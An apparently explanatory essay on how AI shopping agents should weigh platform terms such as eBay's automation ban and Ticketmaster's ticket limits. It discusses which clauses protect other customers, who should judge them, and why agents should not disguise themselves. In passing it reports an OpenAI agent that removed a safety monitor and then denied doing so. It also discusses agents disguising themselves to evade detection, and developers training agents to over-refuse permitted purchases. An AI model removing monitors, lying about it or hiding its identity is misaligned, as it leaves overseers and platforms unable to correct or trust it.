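Outsiders can easily invent a narrower rule that seems workable, so the best evidence for one is that a platform has tried it and it worked at a reasonable cost. A broker can get around a purchase cap, for example, by opening 75 accounts. Shearer would target the broker's profit instead, and argues that reselling a ticket above its face value is already an unfair practice under American consumer law. Shearer estimates that brokers and excessive platform fees together add more than $11 billion a year to the price of live events in the United States. If nobody could resell a $50 seat for more than $50, brokers would have little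 reason to use bots to buy it. But a single ticket seller can't impose that rule on every resale site, so it may still need to restrict software.

A broad ban can also come from legal habit. Llewellyn, the contract scholar behind the idea of blanket assent, told a New York commission in 1954 that engineers leave a wide margin of safety but "business lawyers tend to draft to the edge of the possible" (quoted in Boyack). eBay's lawyers may have banned every kind of automated access because that was easiest to write.

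### Enforcement that costs money

A company's promise to protect customers is easier to believe if it keeps the promise at its own expense. The lawsuit against Ticketmaster is producing evidence about whether the company did this with its ticket limits. According to Axios' *FTC sues Ticketmaster and Live Nation over ticket brokers and fees* (2025), the complaint cites an internal email in which a senior Ticketmaster executive acknowledged that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who break the limits. It also says Ticketmaster collected $3.7 billion in fees on resold tickets from 2019 through 2024, or roughly $600 million a year. Some of that must have come from fans who couldn't use their tickets.

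PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticketmaster, Alleging Illegal Coordination With Brokers and Bait-and-Switch Pricing* reports that Ticketmaster says it blocks 200 million bot attempts a day. That claim and the FTC's allegation that it coordinated with brokers could both be true. Blocking bots helps keep the website running during a big sale, which is in Ticketmaster's interest, while closing brokers' accounts would cost it resale fees. The number of brokers' orders Ticketmaster has cancelled would be better evidence that it puts fans first.

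For most clauses, a lack of enforcement is very weak evidence about whom the clause protects, because companies rarely sue ordinary customers over instructions in the fine print. Hoffman, discussing clauses that expand a company's copyright, cites a review of 279 cases involving contract claims that found no consumers among the defendants. Firm enforcement is also weak evidence when it pays for itself, as it may when a shop blocks agents that skip its advertisements.

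### What other users would want

If a clause protects other customers, they should want it once they understand it. Contract law has a test of whether a customer would have refused the deal because of a term, but that test concerns only the person who accepted the deal. For an agent, the other customers' views matter more, because the clause is supposed to protect them.

Users' clicks to accept terms are poor evidence of what they want. Boyack (2025), in *Abuse of Contract*, cites a survey of 688 adults who had just looked over a contract. Fewer than 9 percent realised that it would send their disputes to arbitration instead of court.

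Boyack's study of online terms is also a good reason not to assume that a clause suits customers just because every website has it. Boyack examined the terms of 100 companies in six industries, looking for four types of clause: those that change how customers can bring disputes, limit the company's liability, limit what a customer can recover if she wins, or let the company change the terms alone. The overwhelming majority of the contracts contained more than one type. Boyack takes this as evidence that competition doesn't keep such clauses out, and that companies may even compete to push costs onto their customers. The study didn't cover automation bans or customers' preferences.

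Looking at what companies accept from one another can be more revealing. Boyack cites a 2008 study in which 75 percent of consumer contracts required arbitration, compared with 10 percent of the same companies' contracts with other businesses. If arbitration were just a better way to settle disputes, the companies would presumably have chosen it more often for themselves. Researchers could study automation bans the same way, by checking whether a marketplace's large business customers, who can negotiate, have accepted the ban it imposes on everyone else.

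Even well-informed customers can be selfish. People who shop easily with a mouse might vote to ban all automated tools, which would take screen readers away from blind customers. An agent can partly correct for this by considering what rules people would choose if they didn't know whether they would have a fast agent, a slow one, a screen reader or no software at all. They would probably want a limit on concert seats per buyer, but they would have little apparent reason to ban comparing lamp prices.

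### What legislators have done

Legislators can hear from customers and rival firms as well as from the platform, so a law that adopts or voids a type of clause is useful evidence about whom that clause protects. The evidence is stronger when a regulator enforces the law. Sicurella (2026) reports in *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* that Elite Events, the broker the FTC accused of using 75 accounts, must pay $300,000 to settle the case. Warner's bill is weaker evidence because it is only one senator's proposal.

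An agent shouldn't infer much about a clause's fairness from the fact that courts enforce it. Boyack cites a study of North Carolina cases in which only 3.37 percent of unconscionability claims succeeded. Some of the failed claims were surely weak, but a clause can be quite unfair and still survive in court.

The answer can also depend on which law seems most similar. A ban on automated price comparison resembles the review bans that Congress voided. But the EU has protected databases against wholesale copying since the 1990s, and a platform could describe its price list as a database. An agent that checks the prices of six lamps is more like someone reading reviews, while a program that copies every price each night is more like someone copying a database.

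### Five clauses compared

The table applies the eight questions to five clauses.

| | Ticket limit per person | Ban on unapproved buying agents | Duty to identify agents | Ban on automated price comparison | Limit on request rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who loses if one person breaks it?** | Another fan | Often only the platform; another buyer if goods are scarce | Usually nobody | Expensive sellers, perhaps the platform | Usually nobody |
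| **Who loses if everyone does?** | Most fans | Buyers of scarce goods; possibly fraud victims | Customers, if nobody can trace faulty agents | Expensive sellers and the platform; shoppers gain | Everyone using the site |
| **Is the good rival?** | Yes | Sometimes | No | No | Yes, when the site is busy |
| **Could a person do the same?** | No | Yes, at ordinary speed | No close equivalent | Yes, but slowly | No, if the limit covers everyone |
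| **Are there exemptions?** | None in the terms; brokers in practice, the FTC alleges | Yes, apparently, at eBay | None known | Possibly for partners | None known |
| **Would a narrower rule work?** | It is already narrow | Often: purchase caps, rate limits, security tests | It is already narrow | Yes, a rate limit | It is already narrow |
| **Does the platform enforce it at a cost?** | Disputed in court | Unclear; enforcement also protects income | Unclear | Unclear; enforcement also protects income | Unclear; enforcement also saves money |
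| **Would others want it?** | Most fans would | For scarce goods | Probably | Probably not | Yes, if the limit is reasonable |
| **What have legislators done?** | US law backs it | A US bill would override it on large platforms | The same bill would require agents' makers to register | No close match in US law | The same bill would allow proportionate limits |
| **Main effect** | Protects other people | Mixed | Mostly protects other people | Mostly protects income | Protects other people |

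The answers don't matter equally, so it would be a mistake to count up the favourable ones. The answers about who loses matter most, because they concern the harm itself. Exemptions and enforcement are only clues to what the platform was trying to do.

The duty to identify agents is the hardest to classify. It lets people trace a faulty agent, but it also makes it easier to enforce a ban that protects platform income. The agent should still identify itself. If the ban is unjustified, the fault is in the ban rather than in the duty to identify, and a false name would also hide the agent from people with a good reason to find it.

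A platform can turn a rate limit that protects other people into one that protects its own income by lowering the limit. At one page a second, an agent can look at 300 lamps in five minutes. At one page a minute, it needs five hours, and most shoppers would give up. A platform could use such a limit to prevent price comparison without mentioning prices. Under Warner's draft, an agent's maker could ask the Federal Trade Commission to review whether a limit was reasonable.

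### Clauses that do both jobs

With a mixed clause, an agent should follow the part that protects other people. To find that part, it has to ask what harm the clause could prevent and whether its planned act could cause that harm. On eBay, an agent should therefore not place last-second bids or buy up scarce stock, and it should stay off the site unless someone independent has tested the agent's security. If none of these problems arises with the lamp, the only remaining reasons to stay off are eBay's wish to keep agents out and the slight duty the woman took on when she clicked "I agree".

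American judges can do something similar. Under a rule that Boyack quotes, a court may keep an unconscionable term but limit how it applies. Warner's draft rule against rewriting terms to keep agents out is harsher. It covers any change with that "purpose, or substantial effect", so a platform couldn't save the change just by showing good intentions.

Courts have a good reason to strike out a clause that goes too far instead of trimming it. If they only trimmed it, the company would lose nothing by trying, because at worst it would end up with the clause it should have written. Partly for this reason, the EU's highest court decided in 2012 that national judges may not rewrite unfair consumer terms. This reason doesn't apply to an agent, because it can't punish eBay by ignoring the whole clause. If it joined a last-second bidding war to protest against eBay's drafting, it would harm the other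 bidders.

Sometimes an agent can't separate the protective part of a clause from the rest because it lacks information. If a shop hides its stock levels, the agent may not know whether it is buying one lamp of forty or the last one.

Harmless agents can also make harmful ones harder to catch. Suppose a shop finds thieves with stolen cards by looking for customers who click like software. If 10,000 honest agents click the same way, the thieves can hide among them, even if every honest agent is buying something plentiful. Agents that identify themselves reduce this problem, but only if thieves can't copy the identification. A cryptographic signature would make copying much harder.

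A third difficulty arises when the platform's income itself protects other people, as with the recipe website's advertisements. If the site lets agents pay a small fee, the agent should offer to pay it. If not, the woman could open the page herself.

When the parts can't be separated, the agent has to compare the harm of wrongly obeying with the harm of wrongly disobeying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordering the lamp by hand would take the woman two minutes and that she values her time at $30 an hour. Obeying the ban costs her $1. If one such order in 200 helps to hide a theft of $300, the average harm is $1.50 per order, so she should place the order herself. If only one in 2,000 does, the average harm is 15 cents, so the agent can reasonably buy the lamp.

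Only the shop is likely to know the real figure, which gives it a good reason to publish one and gives the agent a reason to be cautious when obeying the clause would burden the user little. A woman with severe arthritis might value saving those two minutes at much more than $1, so her agent would need better evidence of harm before it refused to help her.

### When the answers conflict

Suppose a man wants four concert seats for his family, but the limit is two. His agent could get the other two by opening an account in a false name. The seats are scarce, other fans would lose them, most fans want the limit, and federal law supports it. All of this suggests that the clause protects fairness and that the agent should follow it.

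Ticketmaster's own conduct suggests the opposite. The FTC says Ticketmaster gives brokers a program called TradeDesk, which lets them manage tickets from many accounts on one screen. The FTC also alleges that Ticketmaster can use the program to see which brokers are exceeding the limits. If that is true, the company knows who breaks its rule and helps them sell the tickets. The man could fairly conclude that Ticketmaster doesn't care about the limit and feel foolish for obeying it.

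The man's agent should obey the rule anyway. Clues about a company's motives are useful when it's unclear whom a rule protects, but here the agent knows that other fans would lose the seats. The brokers' cheating doesn't reduce that loss. If brokers take 3,000 of the 10,000 seats, the other fans have 7,000 left, and the man's two extra seats come out of those 7,000.

Fairness would require less of him if the seller routinely let ordinary fans buy four seats each. His agent still shouldn't invent a customer, but he could openly ask for four seats like everyone else.

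When most fans keep to the limit, the agent could suggest that his wife enter the sale through her own account and try for two seats. If she succeeds, the other fans still get two fewer seats, but they lose them to a second person who had the same chance as they did.

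## Who should judge a clause if the platform does not?

The man's agent should respect the two-seat limit because other fans want the seats, and the woman's agent may buy the lamp because there are plenty of lamps. If the platform's word isn't enough to settle such cases, someone else has to judge them. That could be the agent, its developer, its user, an independent certifier or a legislature. All of them make mistakes, and most have something to gain by letting agents use the platform.

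### Five possible judges

| Judge | What it knows best | What it gains from leniency | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | The item, its price and any sign of scarcity | No money, though its training may favour finishing tasks | Its user and developer |
| **Developer** | Patterns across many purchases | More customers | Courts, regulators and platforms |
| **User** | Her own needs and what she can risk | The thing she wants | The platform, or an agent that refuses |
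| **Certifier** | How secure and obedient an agent is | Fees, if developers choose and pay it | A regulator |
| **Legislature** | Evidence from many sides | Support from the industry it favours | Voters and courts |

Only the agent sees the purchase. It can read the stock count, notice a queue and check other shops within seconds. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, an announcement from October 2026, argues that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover. But an agent is easy to mislead. A shop could add the words "to protect other customers" to a ban on price comparison, and a man could falsely tell his agent that four seats are for two families. An agent may also misreport what it did. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, mentions an OpenAI agent that removed a safety monitor and then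 denied it.

A developer knows less about any one lamp purchase, but it can see patterns across a million of them. It can notice that its agents win every sale at a certain shop, and it can ask the shop about fraud. In March 2026 OpenAI said that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its concern was about overruling users, but deciding which websites' terms count is a similar job. A developer that trains its agent to obey every clause is still doing that job, because it has decided that a platform's wishes outrank its customers' convenience.

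The woman knows how much she needs help and how badly she would miss her eBay account, so she should judge the risks to herself. But she is a poor judge of whether other fans should lose their seats to her. Goodman reports a worry that people who let agents shop for them will get less practice at balancing price, quality and ethics. They could also get less practice at considering other customers.

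Goodman explains that Senator Warner's draft bill would let the FTC recognize independent bodies to certify agents. A court would presume that a certified agent had met its duties until someone proved otherwise. A certifier can test an agent's security before anyone relies on it, but a test in May can't show whether a shop has only one lamp left in November. Who pays the certifier also matters. Banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

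Legislatures and regulators are slower, but they can hear from everyone. Goodman mentions the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the US Federal Communications Commission made telephone monopolies let customers attach outside devices. AT&T had banned such devices, arguing that they could harm its network. The Commission found that the Carterfone, which linked a two-way radio to a telephone line, did no harm. It struck down the ban on outside devices but still let telephone companies ban harmful ones. Critics of eBay's ban want something close to this, but the Carterfone had been on sale since 1959, and nine years is a long time for a shopper to wait for a ruling.

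Pattison and colleagues prefer legislation partly because legislators can break with precedent. They warn that without new legislation, judges will apply laws written before agents existed, or platforms and AI companies will settle the matter between themselves.

Several parties can share the job of judging a clause. A legislature can void a type of clause, and a certifier can test whether an agent is safe. A developer can then write rules for common cases. That leaves the agent to check the stock and the woman to decide whether to risk her account.

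### Developers profit from access

A developer earns more when its agent can shop everywhere, and eBay may earn more when agents stay out. If eBay's self-interest is a reason to doubt its ban, a developer's self-interest is an equally good reason to doubt a rule that agents can disregard such bans. According to this objection, when agents stop deferring to platforms, their developers decide their ethics instead.

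AI companies write one-sided contracts too. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to anyone who submits input to its products, and Anthropic may suspend people it suspects of breaking the policy. The consumer terms of Anthropic, which makes agents, have also barred people from using its model Claude through bots or scripts without permission or an API key. OpenAI says in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules are "no substitute" for legal, professional or ethical duties. OpenAI meant that its rules can require less than ethics does. eBay's critics, who think a rule can require more, also accept that terms and ethics can differ.

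Competition gives customers some protection from a bad agent. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) expected companies that restrict their users too much to lose business. But competition works against people who aren't customers. A fan buying tickets has a selfish reason to choose an agent that jumps the queue over one that waits its turn. Developers are therefore under the most pressure to be lenient when leniency hurts people other than their customers.

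A developer can also have reasons to be too strict. The 2025 Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and a company that fears a lawsuit like Perplexity's might train its agent to obey every ban. A company that has a deal with eBay might even welcome a ban that keeps out smaller rivals. Under the Spec, instructions from the company that builds an app also outrank the user's, as when a shop's AI assistant steers customers towards the shop's own products. That is fine for a shop's assistant, but the woman's own agent would serve her badly if it steered her towards a partner's lamps.

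A settlement could serve both companies and still be bad for customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Amazon loses $5 in advertising income each time an agent places an order. Amazon might let the agent in if the agent showed sponsored products first, and pay the agent's developer $1 per order. If this restored all the advertising income, Amazon would be $4 better off per order and the developer $1. The shopper would see advertisements again, and other customers would have had no say.

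This objection defeats the view that a developer's verdict should replace the platform's, but it doesn't make eBay's verdict more trustworthy. When both companies have reasons to mislead, an agent should look for independent evidence, and outsiders can often check facts such as whether forty lamps are in stock. The objection is strongest when only the developer can see the facts, such as what its agent does with stored passwords. In those cases, an agent should give its developer's assurances little weight until someone independent has checked them.

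### The same mistake a million times

When a person misreads a rule, other people usually read it correctly. Copies of one model are more likely to get it wrong together.

Suppose a booking site asks visitors not to reload its page constantly, and the site will crash if more than 300 of them do. A thousand people want to book, and each has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding that the request doesn't matter. If they decide separately, about 100 will ignore it, and the number will almost never exceed 130, so the site keeps working. Now suppose all 1,000 send agents built on one model, which has a one in ten chance of misjudging the request. The agents all make the same decision, so there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 reload constantly and crash the site.

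An average of 100 people ignore the request in both cases, but only the shared model ever crashes the site. Real agents would behave less uniformly because their users give them different instructions. Still, a developer that tests its agent on one purchase at a time could easily miss the danger.

A shared mistake is also easier to repair once somebody notices it, since one update can change how every copy behaves, while 1,000 people would each need persuading. But each user sees only her own order, and a platform can't trace a pattern to one model if the agents look like ordinary browsers. The developer is best placed to find the pattern but has the least reason to publicize it. The developer could try a new rule with a small share of its users' agents and invite platforms to report problems before extending the rule to everyone.

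It is harder to notice when an agent wrongly obeys a ban than when it wrongly ignores one. If an agent wrongly obeys a ban a million times and each refusal wastes a dollar's worth of its user's time, users lose $1 million worth of time. Hardly any of them will complain, because they just place the order by hand. A platform that objects to agents has lawyers and can count the agents' visits. A developer will therefore hear much more about bans its agent wrongly ignored, and may gradually train the agent to obey too much.

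### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Under the 2025 version, text that a model found on a web page had no authority by default. This rule protected users from instructions that criminals hide in web pages, but it also meant that the model should treat eBay's clause as information, not an order. The model was to refuse a request only when OpenAI's rules or a higher-ranking instruction required it, and it was not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". An agent that followed those rules would have had little reason to refuse to buy the lamp just because eBay forbade it.

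The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the revision leaves the order of authority essentially unchanged. The top level, which no user can override, now puts more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". That should stop an agent from bypassing the controls on a ticket queue, which US law forbids. Buying the lamp would normally be a breach of contract at most, so the rule probably doesn't cover it, though OpenAI could read "laws" more broadly.

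Third parties may have lost some protection. The 2025 version required models to limit disruption to "non-users" as well as users, and nobody could switch that rule off. According to Mowshowitz, the revision lets users explicitly override the guidance on side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this but cites the view of an AI model, Opus, that it changes little in practice. Constantin reports that firm limits remain where people need protection. Even so, a customer who wants to jump a queue shouldn't decide how much care his agent takes with the other people in it.

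Under the revision, models should also follow "relevant social and professional norms", as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. Waiting in line is a social norm, but a clause that almost nobody has read hardly counts as one, even if it is legally binding.

Newsroom America describes no new guidance on websites' terms of service, but Mowshowitz mentions a new note against getting round prohibitions "through delegation or indirect action". If the note covered websites' rules, an agent that eBay had blocked wouldn't be allowed to send a second program in its place. The note more likely concerns limits set by OpenAI or the people the model works for.

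Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to act like a conscientious professional, who follows relevant policies and laws and doesn't harm or deceive third parties for a client. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its model to treat instructions in outside documents as information. The constitution doesn't explain whether a shop's ban on agents is a relevant policy. Someone who favours deference could say it obviously is, while a critic could answer that a conscientious assistant would first ask what the ban was for.

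Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of the document's ideals. Published rules let outsiders compare an agent's conduct with what its developer promised, but only tests and records of the agent's purchases can show how the agent treats a doubtful ban.

### What an agent can do about a doubtful ban

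An agent can comply, leave the final step to its user, seek permission or go ahead openly.

An agent that fully complied with eBay's ban couldn't open the listing. It could still identify the lamp from the manufacturer's website and let her find it on eBay. That is the right course when ignoring the ban would probably hurt someone else, or when she would rather follow the terms.

If the agent fills the basket and stops, it still technically breaks the ban. But a person decides whether to spend the money, and can catch a wrong item or notice that only one is left. This suits cases where the agent is unsure about the stock or where losing the account would be a disaster. A seller whose income depends on eBay should probably place her own orders.

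An agent that mentioned the terms before every order would soon teach its user to approve without reading, just as she accepted the terms without reading them when she joined. OpenAI raised a similar concern in 2025 about agents that ask for too many trivial confirmations. One plain warning per website would be better, as long as the agent repeats it when the rules or the risks change. The agent should give the warning even if it predicts she won't mind. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its model not to treat a prediction of what a user might decide as a decision she has made.

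Asking eBay for permission makes little sense for one lamp, since eBay sets no criteria for granting it and the woman wants the lamp this week. It makes much more sense for a developer, which can ask once for a million users and may learn something from the reply. If eBay explains that thieves are using similar software to test stolen cards, the developer has a reason to change its agent. Wanting to be able to say that nobody objected is a bad reason for a developer not to ask. If eBay refuses, the agent should stay out, as it would if eBay had blocked it, and the developer can challenge the decision in public or in court.

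The agent can reasonably go ahead when it has good evidence that nobody else will lose out, its user knows the risk, and the platform hasn't refused or blocked it. It should also use its own name, keep a record of what it did and answer truthfully if the platform asks.

### Why doubt is no excuse for disguise

John Rawls's account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) offers one reason why the agent shouldn't pretend to be a person, even if it may set eBay's clause aside. Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who practise it act openly, give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they reject one law without rejecting law in general.

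People have used the same method against a private company's rules. In 1960 four Black students sat down, in full view of the staff, at a whites-only Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. Their cause was far more serious than a shopper's wish to use an AI agent, so the comparison helps only with how to break a rule, not whether to.

Openness is useful to an agent because the agent may be wrong. If it buys the lamp under its own name, eBay can stop it, complain to the developer or explain a danger that the agent couldn't see. If the agent disguises itself, eBay can't do any of this, so the agent has to be right even about things that only eBay knows. Openness also checks the developer's self-interest. A developer that would break a clause only if the platform couldn't find out probably doesn't have much confidence in its reasons.

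Rejecting a rule also doesn't remove the duty to be honest. A passenger who thinks a fare is unjust might refuse to pay and tell the inspector why. If he forges a ticket instead, he wrongs the inspector by deceiving him, and even an unfair fare doesn't excuse that.

Disguise also burdens other people. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which websites build defences against automated visitors and developers soon find ways round them. Customers who have never used an agent then have to solve more puzzles to prove that they are human. Pattison and colleagues also argue that a platform may be deceiving its customers under US consumer law if it promises full access but quietly blocks agents. A customer can complain to a regulator about that, but the platform's conduct doesn't give her agent permission to lie.

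Rawls's account fits the lamp case badly in other ways. He was writing about citizens who appeal to the majority's sense of justice over a serious wrong, normally after ordinary appeals have failed. The woman isn't appealing to anyone. Her agent sets aside at most a slight duty, so it needs less justification than a protester does, but it can't claim a protester's moral credit either. Rawls's protesters also risk punishment themselves, whereas the agent's choice may lose the woman her account. So the agent has to be open with her first, and then with eBay.

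Openness is not always required, either. People who hid escaped slaves didn't notify the authorities, and hardly anyone thinks they should have. The philosopher Candice Delmas defends some covert lawbreaking against serious injustice in *A Duty to Resist* (2018). In a less dramatic case, ProPublica investigated Amazon with software that posed as an ordinary customer. If Amazon had recognized the software, it could have spoiled the test by showing better prices. The public learned something from the published findings that an open test might have missed. Saving the woman two minutes at the checkout is a much weaker reason for deception.

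A customer with severe arthritis has a stronger case if eBay blocks her agent, because she may not be able to shop there comfortably without it. She shouldn't have to reveal her disability to every website, so her agent doesn't have to mention it, but the agent still shouldn't claim to be a person if eBay asks. It could help her write to eBay for an exemption, buy the lamp from a shop that accepts agents, or do everything except the final click.
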